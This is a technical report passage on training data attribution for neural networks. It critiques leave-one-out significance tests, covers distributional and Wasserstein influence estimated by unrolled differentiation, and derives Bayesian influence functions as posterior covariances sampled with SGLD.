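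The evidence that larger models are noisier is weaker than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues compare 0.025 for the two-layer network on MNIST with 0.370 for the three-layer network, but their full list of experiments shows that the second figure comes from runs with different starting weights. The matching figure for the two-layer network is 0.331, so the extra layer made little difference. The vision transformer differs from the two-layer network in pretraining as well as complexity. It classified 89% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 37% for the two-layer network. A pretrained model may depend less on any one of the new images.

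Nor is there a clear trend with the size of the dataset. With varying starting weights, the leave-one-out p-values for the two-layer network on MNIST were:

| Training images | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean p-value | 0.058 | 0.421 | 0.714 | 0.675 | 0.331 | 0.374 |

A test on 1,000 pairs with the full set of 60,000 training images gave 0.761. Single examples should be easier to detect in small datasets, because one image among 150 should matter more than one among 60,000. But the results from small datasets may not carry over to models that generalise well, since the CIFAR-10 network fitted about 99% of its training images and failed on most of the test images.

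### Local and global change

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the approximate methods agree with retraining. For every pair, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the leave-one-out effect and of each method's score over the fifty samples, then correlated these figures across pairs. No method's mean score correlated with the leave-one-out mean, but the standard deviations did correlate for every method except Grad-Cos.

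Their explanation for the disagreement in the means is that the methods measure a local change to the model, while retraining makes a global one. To show this, they took one additional gradient step on z_m after training had finished. If η is the step size, the step changes the weights by −η∇L(z_m, θ), and the query loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla L(z_q, \theta)^{\top} \nabla L(z_m, \theta)$$

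This is the Grad-Dot score multiplied by −η. Influence functions, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos all correlated with the effect of the additional step, though some had the opposite sign because of how they are defined. Leave-one-out retraining changes every update that would have used the example, from the start of training, and the effects can build up.

Noise could also produce a low correlation. Suppose the noise in the leave-one-out means has nine times the variance of the true effects across pairs. Even the true effects would then correlate with the measured means at only 1/√10, or about 0.32. When Nguyen and colleagues kept only the low-noise pairs, the correlations rose but stayed weak, which suggests that noise and the local approximation both contributed.

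The result agrees with the earlier finding by Bae, Ng and colleagues that damped influence functions describe models near the trained one. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that researchers should separate the quantity they want to estimate from the approximation they use.

### Problems with the test

The criticisms in this part follow from the formulas as printed and do not come from a published critique. The first concerns the standard error. In the variance formula the cross terms cancel, because the deviations of each group from its own mean add up to zero. This leaves

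$$\mathrm{Var}[\tau] = s_a^2 + s_b^2$$

where s_a² and s_b² are the variances of the query loss in the two groups. The T² differences therefore contain no more information than the 2T losses that went into them. If all the models are independent, the variance of τ̄ is about (s_a² + s_b²)/T. The printed test divides by T² instead, so its standard error is too small by a factor of about √T, or seven when T = 50.

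In the invented example with five seeds, the mean effect was 0.0022. An ordinary two-sample test gives a standard error of about 0.0077 and a p-value of about 0.78, while the printed formula gives about 0.0031 and 0.49. With fifty independent models in each group, about 78% of the pairs that have no effect would be significant at the 0.05 level under the printed test, instead of the 5% expected.

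Using late checkpoints as samples makes the standard error even less reliable. Five checkpoints from one run share nearly all of their training history, though Nguyen and colleagues describe their samples as independent. If the query losses of any two have a correlation of 0.8, the five provide as much information about the mean as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent models, and all fifty samples provide as much as about twelve.

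Both problems should make the p-values too small, but many of the reported p-values look too large. In a correct test, p-values for pairs with no effect average 0.5, and real effects lower the average. Nguyen and colleagues list 18 experiments, and the mean leave-one-out p-value is above 0.5 in 12 of them. Because pairs share training runs, chance could push one experiment's average above 0.5, but it is unlikely to explain so many.

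A probable cause is that the test ignores the matching between runs. The models trained with and without an example start from the same weights, and only that example's loss differs, so the two models may end up very similar if training is short. Suppose the query loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, but removing the example raises it by 0.001 to 0.002 for every seed. Comparing runs with the same seed would show this small, very consistent effect, while comparing every run with every other run would hide it among the larger differences between seeds.

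Let r be the correlation between the query losses of matched runs, and let both groups have variance s². If the T matched pairs are independent, the variance of τ̄ is 2s²(1 − r)/T, while the test uses about 2s²/T². The test is overconfident if r is below 1 − 1/T, which is 0.98 for T = 50, and too cautious if r is above it. Correlations that high are plausible after 75 updates, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report them. The experiments may also have used a different calculation from the printed one.

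A paired test would avoid these problems. It would average the five checkpoints of each run, take the difference within each matched pair of runs, and compare the mean of the ten differences with their standard deviation divided by √10. The mean must exceed about 0.72 standard deviations to be significant at the 0.05 level. This test appears to use less data than the original, but the ten differences can reasonably be treated as independent.

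The simplified variance formula also suggests another explanation for the correlated standard deviations, which Nguyen and colleagues take as evidence that the methods and retraining agree on which pairs are stable. For a given query, s_b² is identical for every training example, and s_a² probably changes little with which example is left out. The leave-one-out standard deviation may therefore reflect how unstable the query is and depend little on the training example. Approximate methods could match it because their scores also vary more on queries that the model handles differently from run to run.

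These problems affect the p-values and the choice of low-noise pairs more than the broader claim about noise. K and Søgaard, who did not use this test, found that leave-one-out effects often differed between seeds.

### What a low p-value means in practice

Even a correct p-value depends on the number of runs, so it is not a fixed property of a pair. Suppose the mean effect is a tenth of the standard deviation of a single difference. A typical p-value is then about 0.48 with 50 independent differences, 0.05 with 400, and 0.002 with 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues found that p-values fell as they added checkpoints. Their two figures for the two-layer CIFAR-10 network with varying data order may be another instance. One table gives 0.487 with all fifty samples. Another lists 0.623 as using only the final checkpoints, although the full list of experiments labels that figure as using all fifty samples.

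A high p-value may therefore mean only that there were too few runs. A low one means the average effect is probably not zero, but the effect may be tiny and may have the opposite sign in nearly half of all runs. Nguyen and colleagues also give a version of their criterion that better reflects this variation across runs, which is that the standard deviation of τ should be much smaller than the average of |τ|. More runs make the estimate of the ratio between these two quantities more precise without pushing it toward zero or infinity.

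They call Grad-Cos overconfident because its scores are stable across seeds while the leave-one-out effects are not. But an ideal method for estimating the average effect would give the same score for every seed. The stronger objection is that Grad-Cos's mean scores did not track the leave-one-out means.

Testing many pairs can also produce false positives. With a correct test and no real effects, about 6,750 of the 135,000 MNIST pairs would have p-values below 0.05. These errors can occur together, since Vary and colleagues point out that all queries share the same training runs and therefore have correlated noise. Confirming a list of low-noise pairs would require checking it on new seeds, much as Feldman and Zhang repeated their search with separate pools of models.

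Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for low-noise pairs of training examples and queries. This is a sensible warning but hard to follow, because finding these pairs takes the repeated retraining that attribution methods are meant to avoid. Using the standard deviation of an approximate method's scores as a guide would take less computation, but it may identify unstable queries without identifying reliable training examples.

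Checking several seeds is still worthwhile when fully retraining the model for every example takes too much compute. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the training images and ranked all the training images by their influence on themselves, which should be high for mislabelled images. The share of mislabelled images near the top of the ranking varied widely with the model used, so someone cleaning a dataset with one model's scores can't know whether that model ranks the errors unusually well or badly.

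### How later work responded

Later researchers still treated attribution scores as random, but most did not adopt the pair-by-pair test. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, which Elisa Nguyen also co-wrote, averages scores over seeds and reports the LDS instead of testing each pair. Its influence functions reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging often raised this to 0.6. These figures do not contradict the poor results for single pairs, because the LDS tests the removal of many examples at once.

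Scores can also look stable for groups of examples when they are unstable for individual ones. *dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for attribution, computed the LDS of several methods with models from five seeds. The error bars were generally small, except for methods that performed very poorly. But the LDS combines many scores into one figure, so two models can have the same LDS and still give different training examples the highest score for a query.

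Mlodozeniec and colleagues dispute the pessimistic reading of leave-one-out experiments. They argue that the method works but is noisy, so it needs many more runs.

*f-INE* keeps the hypothesis test but reports how easily one could tell from a measurement whether the model was trained with or without an example. When the two distributions of measurements are normal with the same standard deviation, this depends only on μ, the difference between their means divided by that standard deviation. Unlike a p-value, μ does not change systematically as the number of runs grows. If μ = 0.1, a test on one model with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the example's removal only about 6% of the time.

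Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings with and without the example. *f-INE* instead collects gradient measurements throughout a single run. Successive measurements are not strictly independent, so *f-INE* trains a second model and subtracts that model's signals to reduce the correlation. A single run has only one set of starting weights, so its measurements cannot directly show how the effect varies between seeds.

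## Influence as a change in the distribution of trained models

A t-test measures whether the average measurement changes and treats the spread between seeds as noise. Training data can also affect that spread, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an example's influence as the difference between two distributions of measurements, one from models trained with the example and one from models trained without it.

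### Three ways to compare distributions

Let μ_D again be the retraining distribution, and write ν_D for the distribution of the measurement f(z_q, θ) when θ comes from μ_D. The distributional influence of z_m is

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z_m) = \Delta\big(\nu_D,\ \nu_{D \setminus z_m}\big)$$

where Δ is a function that compares two distributions. If X is the measurement with the example and Y the measurement without it, the three main choices are:

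- **Mean influence:** E[Y] − E[X]. This is the expected leave-one-out effect (Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the opposite sign).
- **Variance influence:** Var(Y) − Var(X).
- **Wasserstein influence:** the Wasserstein-2 distance W₂ between the two distributions.

The Wasserstein distance comes from a problem about moving earth. Picture each distribution as a pile of soil along a line, and suppose that moving a unit of soil costs the square of the distance it travels. W₂ is the square root of the lowest total cost of turning one pile into the other. When the measurement is a single number, the cheapest plan keeps the soil in order. For two samples of n measurements, one can therefore sort both, match the smallest with the smallest and so on, and compute

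$$W_2^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\big)^2$$

Suppose the measurement has a normal distribution N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and removing an example changes this to N(0, 4). The mean influence is 0 and the variance influence is 3. Moving each value x to 2x, a distance of |x|, turns the first distribution into the second. The average squared distance is the original variance, 1, so W₂ = 1. For any two normal distributions, W₂² is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

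Very different changes can have the same Wasserstein influence:

| Distribution after removal, starting from N(0, 1) | Change in mean | Change in variance | W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 4): runs disagree more | 0 | +3 | 1 |
| N(1, 1): every run shifts up | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0: all runs agree | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Ranking examples by Wasserstein influence identifies those whose removal changes the distribution in some way, but not whether they help or harm. Mean and variance influence have a sign, but each misses the changes that the other detects.

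Squaring the distances also gives heavy weight to rare, large changes. Suppose every run has the same loss, and removing an example raises it by 10 in one run out of a hundred. The mean loss rises by only 0.1, but W₂ is √(0.01 × 10²) = 1. This weighting is useful if occasional failures are a concern, but unwanted if you can discard a failed run and train again.

The definition also assumes that the rest of the data stays the same when z_m is removed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* points out that this assumption fails when a learner's behaviour affects the data it receives later, because removing one example then changes the later data.

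### Estimating the distribution after removal

The direct way to estimate distributional influence is to train many models with the example and many without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid the second group of runs by predicting where each run in the first group would have ended:

1. Train several models on the full dataset with different seeds.
2. For each run, use unrolled differentiation to compute the response r, the derivative of the final weights with respect to how much the example is downweighted.
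3. Shift each model's weights by the change that its response predicts for full removal.
4. Take the measurement on the original and shifted models, and compute Δ between the two samples.

In step 4 one can also skip the shifted models and add the predicted change, ∇f·r, directly to each original measurement.

To derive the response, multiply the gradient of z_m by 1 − ε wherever training uses it, so that ε = 0 keeps the example and ε = 1 removes it. Let 𝓑_t be the batch at step t, B its size and η_t the learning rate. Differentiating one step of stochastic gradient descent with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives a pair of updates:

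$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_{n \in \mathcal{B}_t} \nabla L(z_n, \theta_t)$$

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_{n \in \mathcal{B}_t} \nabla^2 L(z_n, \theta_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\mathbf{1}[m \in \mathcal{B}_t]\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta_t)$$

The response starts at zero because the starting weights do not depend on the data. Whenever z_m appears in a batch, the last term adds the step that training would have skipped without z_m. The middle term carries this difference through later steps. With one weight, a curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the difference by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so about 11% remains after ten steps. The difference grows in directions of negative curvature.

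With this recursion, the predicted weights after removal are θ_T + r_T, where T is the last step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write the shift as r_T/N, which corresponds to a different scaling of ε.

Each update uses only the current weights, response and batch, so the computer can discard everything earlier. Memory use therefore stays constant however long training lasts, while computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps. The computer also doesn't have to store a Hessian, because it can calculate Hessian-vector products directly, with roughly as much computation as a gradient requires.

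Memory use grows with the number of examples tested. Each example, or group of examples removed together, needs its own response, with one number per weight. For 50,000 images and a network with 10 million weights, the responses would contain 500 billion numbers. Optimisers that keep a running state, such as momentum or Adam, also need the derivative of that state. Working backwards through training covers every training example in one pass, but only for a single measurement. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use influence functions as a less computationally demanding substitute for the response, based on theorems discussed later in this report.

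It may seem odd that a linear approximation can predict a change in spread. It can because each model has its own response. Here are invented figures for five models:

| Model | Original measurement | Predicted shift | Shifted measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | +0.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 6.0 | +0.4 | 6.4 |

The mean stays at 4.0, but the sample variance rises from 2.5 to 3.6, and W₂ is about 0.28. If s is the predicted shift, the change in variance is

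$$\mathrm{Var}(f + s) - \mathrm{Var}(f) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, s) + \mathrm{Var}(s)$$

When the shifts are small, the change in variance depends mainly on the covariance between the measurements and their shifts. The variance rises if removal raises high measurements and lowers low ones, and falls if removal brings them closer together.

A weakness of the procedure is that every shifted model stays close to the original. If removing an example sends one run in a hundred to a completely different solution, the derivatives along the original runs may not show it. This estimate of Wasserstein distance may therefore miss rare changes that the distance itself weights heavily.

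### Tests on small networks

The first test used UCI Concrete, a small dataset for predicting the strength of concrete from eight features. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 networks of about 34,000 weights each for 580 steps. They then removed a random 10% of the training data, predicted the new distribution of outputs with exact unrolled differentiation, and retrained to check. The outputs after retraining were closer to the predictions than to the original outputs, in both mean and Wasserstein distance. This is good evidence that the procedure works for a small network and a large deletion. It is weaker evidence for single examples, because the test removed roughly a hundred at once.

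In a synthetic regression with one input, the most influential training point depended on how influence was measured. Removing x₃₀ changed the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing x₃₁ changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between training runs, and x₃₁ had the largest Wasserstein influence. An attribution method that only averaged over seeds would have missed most of the effect of removing x₃₁.

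On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find training examples whose removal would reduce the variance of a measurement while hardly changing its mean. Retraining confirmed the predicted changes. Such examples therefore exist outside synthetic data, but a few successful cases do not show how common they are or how reliably influence functions find them.

They also trained five latent diffusion models, which generate images, on the art collection ArtBench. For a given generated image, mean influence, Wasserstein influence and the scores from a single seed each produced a different list of the most influential training images. The comparison does not show which list best predicts the results of retraining, and with only five models, some of the differences could be noise.

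### A distributional version of the LDS

With enough retraining, the ordinary LDS compares the actual and predicted mean influence of removing random groups of examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues generalise it by allowing any Δ. For random training subsets S₁, …, S_M, the score is

$$\mathrm{LDS}_\Delta = \mathrm{Spearman}\Big(\big\{\Delta(\nu_D, \nu_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\Delta(\nu_D, \hat\nu_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

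where ν̂ is the distribution that the attribution method predicts. They used 20 subsets, each missing 10% of the data, and trained 50 models on each subset and 50 more on the full dataset, or 1,050 models for each setting. The original LDS experiments of Park and colleagues left out half the data.

The new scores showed differences that the ordinary LDS did not. Under the ordinary LDS, influence functions performed about equally well with the full Hessian and with a simpler version that ignores interactions between layers' parameters, but the two versions differed when Mlodozeniec and colleagues scored them by Wasserstein influence. Only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance. The MNIST result is therefore best read as showing that influence functions can find some examples that affect variance, not that they rank such effects well in general.

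The size of the predicted shifts also matters more for changes in variance than for changes in the mean. Multiplying all the shifts by ten leaves the ranking of predicted changes in the mean, and so the ordinary LDS, unchanged. It can change the ranking of predicted changes in variance, because the Cov(f, s) term grows tenfold and the Var(s) term a hundredfold. Approximations such as EK-FAC often predict the right pattern of changes at the wrong scale. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct the scale without retraining. They multiply training gradients by the true Hessian and then by the approximate inverse, which would return the original gradients if the inverse were exact. They then rescale the inverse to bring the result as close as possible to the original gradients. This correction slightly improved the variance and Wasserstein scores and did not change the ordinary LDS.

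They also compared how the measures rank the 20 subsets after actual retraining. The table compares the ranking by the size of the mean shift with the other two. The distance is the total number of places the subsets move between two rankings, with a maximum of 200. The last row, added here for comparison, gives the expected values for two unrelated rankings.

| Setting | Mean shift compared with | Distance between rankings | Overlap in the top 10% |
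|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Concrete | Wasserstein | 27.4 | 47% |
| MNIST | Wasserstein | 32.2 | 54% |
| UCI Concrete | Variance | 129.7 | 8% |
| MNIST | Variance | 106.3 | 11% |
| Unrelated rankings | | 133 | 10% |

Wasserstein influence mostly follows the mean shift, one of the components of W₂. The variance ranking is only weakly related to the mean ranking, and on UCI Concrete the two are about as far apart as random orderings. Variance may carry separate information, but noise in the variance estimates would produce the same result. If the measurements are normal, a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%, and removing 10% of the data may change the variance by less than that. The success of unrolled differentiation suggests that the rankings are not entirely noise.

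Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein version as the default for benchmarks, but they do not discuss the drawback that Wasserstein influence has no sign. A method that predicted the right size but the wrong direction of change for every subset, such as a rise of 0.1 where retraining produced a fall of 0.1, could get a perfect score, even though its ordinary LDS would be −1. It would be safer to report both scores, or to measure the distance between the predicted and retrained distributions directly, as in the first UCI Concrete test.

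They also argue that the Wasserstein version requires almost no extra computation. This is true for an evaluator who already has 50 runs per subset. But the noise correction of Vary and colleagues makes the ordinary LDS usable with two runs per subset, and two runs provide very little information about the shape of a distribution.

### How many runs the higher moments need

Estimating a change in variance by retraining takes more runs than estimating a comparable change in the mean. Let σ be the standard deviation of a normally distributed measurement, and suppose we train n models with an example and n without it. The standard error is about σ√(2/n) for the change in mean and 2σ²/√n for the change in variance. With 50 runs in each group, these standard errors are about 0.2σ and 28% of the variance. Detecting a 10% change in variance at two standard errors would take about 1,600 runs in each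 group, compared with 800 for a mean shift of 0.1σ. Heavy-tailed distributions require more runs, as do higher moments such as skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. If removing an example makes 1% of training runs fail, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 runs will fail.

Wasserstein distance is also never negative, so noise inflates estimates of it. Two independent samples of 50 runs from the same distribution will typically be about a quarter of a standard deviation apart, or slightly more. Estimating Wasserstein influence this way would therefore make every training example with no effect appear to have some.

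The shifting procedure avoids much of this noise because it pairs each shifted model with its original. An example with zero response gets a distance of exactly zero. In the ideal case where every shift is 5% of the model's distance from the mean, any two models with different measurements are enough to show that the variance rises by about 10%. Real responses are less regular, but a handful of runs may still give a usable prediction. Checking that prediction can take many more runs. In a leave-one-out experiment discussed later, Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed hundreds of seeds to estimate the means alone.

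### Distributions over training examples

*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, a workshop paper by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), has a similar title but studies a different distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues study how the results for one training example and one target vary across seeds. Meeus and colleagues also fix a target text, but they average each training example's results across seeds into a single influence value and study how these values vary between examples.

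They asked how language models memorise text that has near-duplicates. They took 1,000 question-and-answer records and added 100 more questions, each with five versions of its answer. One version was the original, and the other four each had one token (a word or part of a word) replaced at random. They then fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, 1,000 times on random halves of the 1,500 records and applied Feldman and Zhang's method, using loss instead of accuracy.

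| Average per record | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on itself | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap of generated and true answer (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

A record with near-duplicates has less influence on itself, which makes it look less memorised, yet the model reproduces much more of its answer. As with the two nearly identical photographs discussed earlier, the model can learn from one copy when another is missing. A random half of the data that omits the record still includes at least one of its four near-duplicates about 94% of the time. The ratio in the last row shows this effect. Meeus and colleagues also trained 1,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 data, and the six lowest-ratio images they examined all had natural near-duplicates in the training set.

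This is a useful warning against relying on a single influence score, but it does not address training randomness because averaging over models removes the differences between seeds before the analysis begins.

### What the approach offers for a single model

Distributional influence is a property of the training procedure, so it is of limited use to someone who has only one finished model. Unrolled differentiation needs access to the training run, and estimating a change in variance needs at least two runs. Influence functions applied to one model give a single predicted shift, which is a noisy estimate of the mean influence and contains no information about a change in spread.

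Even a perfect estimate of both distributions would not answer the owner's question. In the invented example with five models, removing the training example does not change the mean, but it raises the measurement of model 5 by 0.4. The two distributions are not enough to recover that figure because they do not show which original model corresponds to which shifted one. However, Ilyas and Engstrom observe that a near-perfect method for single models becomes a near-perfect method for the average when repeated over seeds. The same holds for the full distribution.

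*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes a different quantity to estimate when only the final weights are available. One continues training from those weights on the full dataset and, separately, on the dataset without the example, then compares the results. This further training is also random, so ideally one averages over its seeds. The comparison measures how sensitive the final model is to the example, which may differ from what the example contributed during the original training.

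A Bayesian alternative is to sample models near the trained one from a local posterior. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) does this and describes its score as a form of distributional attribution that measures the shift in the mean, using a posterior instead of the retraining distribution.

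## Influence as a covariance under a Bayesian posterior

Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict how an example changes the distribution of trained models by differentiating through every step of several training runs. Replacing the retraining distribution with a Bayesian posterior makes the calculation much shorter. The effect of an example on the average measurement is then a covariance, which one can estimate from posterior samples without a Hessian or a record of training.

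### The covariance identity

Suppose that the loss L(z_i, θ) is the negative log-likelihood of example z_i, and give each example a weight β_i in the posterior:

$$p_\beta(\theta \mid D) = \frac{1}{Z(\beta)} \exp\Big(-\sum_i \beta_i L(z_i, \theta)\Big)\, p(\theta)$$

Z(β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary posterior, and setting β_m to 0 removes z_m. The posterior mean of a measurement f is A(β)/Z(β), where A(β) is the integral of f times the exponential and the prior. Differentiating the exponential with respect to β_m brings down a factor of −L(z_m, θ), or −L_m for short. When all the weights are 1, this gives

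$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial \beta_m} = -Z\,\mathbb{E}[f L_m], \qquad \frac{\partial Z}{\partial \beta_m} = -Z\,\mathbb{E}[L_m]$$

and the quotient rule yields

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial \beta_m} = -\mathbb{E}[f L_m] + \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[L_m] = -\mathrm{Cov}(f, L_m)$$

This is the Bayesian influence function from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025, revised 2026). Suppose f is the loss on a query. If the models that fit z_m well also tend to fit the query well, the two losses have a positive covariance, so giving z_m more weight lowers the average loss on the query. Removing z_m reduces its weight by 1, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is +Cov(f, L_m) in the sign convention used so far.

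An example's influence on its own loss is −Var(L_m), which is never positive. The same samples can also estimate variance influence, because the derivative of the variance of f is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{Var}(f)}{\partial \beta_m} = -\mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}f)^2 (L_m - \mathbb{E}L_m)\big]$$

If the models that fit z_m badly also have unusual measurements, putting more weight on z_m makes the measurements less spread out. This effect is a third moment, which generally takes more samples to estimate than a covariance.

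### Where the identity comes from

Statisticians knew this identity long before anyone used it for neural networks. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, cite versions from 1986 onwards in work on Bayesian robustness, the study of how far a conclusion depends on the choice of prior and likelihood. In their theorem, α is any quantity that the prior or likelihood depends on, and the derivative of a posterior mean with respect to α is the covariance of the measurement with the derivative of the log density. The main condition is that the derivative can be taken inside the integral.

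Giordano and colleagues used the theorem in reverse, calculating covariances from the derivatives of means. They worked with variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. This approximation often gives good means but poor covariances, and its means are easy to differentiate.

*The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (Giordano and Broderick, 2023) uses the identity to estimate how much a posterior mean would vary if the data were a fresh sample from the same population. One of its applications is a forecast of the 2016 US presidential election, which would have been somewhat different if the pollsters had reached other people. The usual method, the bootstrap, recomputes the posterior for many resampled datasets. Giordano and Broderick instead run the sampler once, multiply each data point's covariance by N, and take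 the variance of these scores across the data points. This estimate converges to the right answer when the number of parameters is fixed, even if the model is wrong, but it generally doesn't when the number of parameters grows with the dataset. The covariance identity is still exact in that case.

In *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, Iba (2023) studied the matrix W whose entries are Cov(L_i, L_j) for all pairs of training examples. Apart from the sign, W lists every example's influence on every other. If a few eigenvectors account for most of W, they can approximate the influence of every example on any measurement. The error is at most the standard deviation of the measurement times the square root of the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

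Iba also discusses a second-order version of the identity. For removing one example, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{D \setminus z_m}[f] \approx \mathbb{E}[f] + \mathrm{Cov}(f, L_m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}f)(L_m - \mathbb{E}L_m)^2\big]$$

*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also starts from Bayesian principles and derives one equation that covers several existing measures of a model's sensitivity to its data. The paper's sensitivity estimates, computed during training, predicted how well models would generalise to unseen test data.

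### A case with one parameter

A model with one parameter w shows how the Bayesian and classical formulas differ. Let the data be n numbers z_1, …, z_n, let the loss on z_i be (w − z_i)²/2, and let the prior be flat. The posterior is then a normal distribution whose mean is the average of the data and whose variance is 1/n. Write a_i for the posterior mean minus z_i, and u for the deviation of w from the posterior mean. The loss becomes

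$$L_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_i + u)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}a_i^2 + a_i u + \tfrac{1}{2}u^2$$

The constant has no effect on covariances, and u and u² are uncorrelated because the normal distribution is symmetric. Since Var(u) = 1/n and Var(u²) = 2/n²,

$$-\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, L_j) = -\frac{a_i a_j}{n} - \frac{1}{2n^2}$$

The classical influence function uses the best-fitting w, where the gradients are a_i and a_j and the total loss has curvature n, so it gives only −a_i a_j/n. With n = 10, a_i = 1 and a_j = 2, the classical influence is −0.2 and the Bayesian influence is −0.205.

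Giving z_i more weight moves the posterior mean towards z_i, which accounts for the first term. It also narrows the posterior, which lowers the average loss at every point regardless of the point's value and accounts for the extra term. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) bases a score on this kind of narrowing alone, using a log ratio of variances that ignores labels. Ordinary training does not produce the extra term here, because every run reaches the same best-fitting w.

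In this example we can also calculate what happens when z_i is actually removed:

| Calculation | Increase in the loss at z_j |
|---|---|
| Classical influence function | 0.200 |
| Actual increase at the best-fitting w | 0.228 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.205 |
| Bayesian, with the second-order term | 0.2305 |
| Actual increase in the posterior mean loss | 0.234 |

Treating removal as a small change in weight causes a larger error (0.029) than leaving out the narrowing (0.005). The Bayesian influence function is an exact derivative, but like the classical one, it gives only a linear approximation of the effect of removal.

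The narrowing term shrinks quickly as the dataset grows, but it also grows with the number of parameters. With d parameters instead of one, it is d/(2n²). For a general model with a unique minimum and an approximately normal posterior, Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term is the classical influence function and that the next correction includes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H_f\, H_{\mathrm{tot}}^{-1}\, H_m\, H_{\mathrm{tot}}^{-1}\big)$$

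Here H_f, H_m and H_tot are the second-derivative matrices of the measurement, the loss on z_m and the total training loss, respectively. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, so the expansion shows how the two formulas are related but does not guarantee that they agree in practice.

### Sampling near one trained model

Because sampling the full posterior of a large network is impractical, Kreer and colleagues use a local posterior, in which a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ* replaces the prior:

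$$p_\gamma(\theta \mid D, \theta^*) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta\sum_i L(z_i, \theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2\Big)$$

The localization strength γ controls how close the samples stay to θ*. The inverse temperature β, now a single number, controls how much weight the training loss gets. The score is −Cov(f, L_m) under this distribution. The derivative also contains a factor of β, but leaving it out rescales all the scores equally.

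They draw samples with SGLD. If η is the step size and 𝓑_t is a random batch of B training examples, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\frac{\beta N}{B}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{B}_t}\nabla L(z_k, \theta_t) + \gamma(\theta_t - \theta^*)\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \eta I)$$

The first term in the brackets moves the weights towards lower training loss and the second moves them back towards θ*. The Gaussian noise keeps them from settling at one point. The full procedure is:

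1. Start several independent chains of SGLD steps from θ*, and discard the first steps of each if necessary.
2. At each remaining step, run the model on every training example and query of interest, and record the losses. These examples need not be in the batch that supplies the gradient.
3. Pool the draws from all the chains and compute the sample covariance between each training example's losses and each query's losses.

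The method needs no Hessian, works for any differentiable network, and does not require θ* to be a minimum. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) has since used it for anomaly detection. However, all the chains start from the same trained model, so their spread covers only that model's neighbourhood and does not measure how much models trained from different seeds vary.

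Raw covariances tend to favour training examples whose losses fluctuate a lot. Suppose the query's loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across draws. One training example's loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9 with the query's loss, while another's has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.1. Their covariances with the query's loss are 0.0009 and 0.002, so the second example ranks higher. Kreer and colleagues use correlations for their visual comparisons. Correlations make related examples easier to find, but only the covariance estimates the effect of changing an example's weight.

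A language model's loss on a text is the sum of its losses on each token, so one can also record each token's loss separately and compute an influence for every pair of tokens. For Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, the most strongly correlated tokens included translations ("She" and "elle") and different ways of writing a number ("3" and "three"). These matches are plausible, but they don't show what removing a text from the training data would do.

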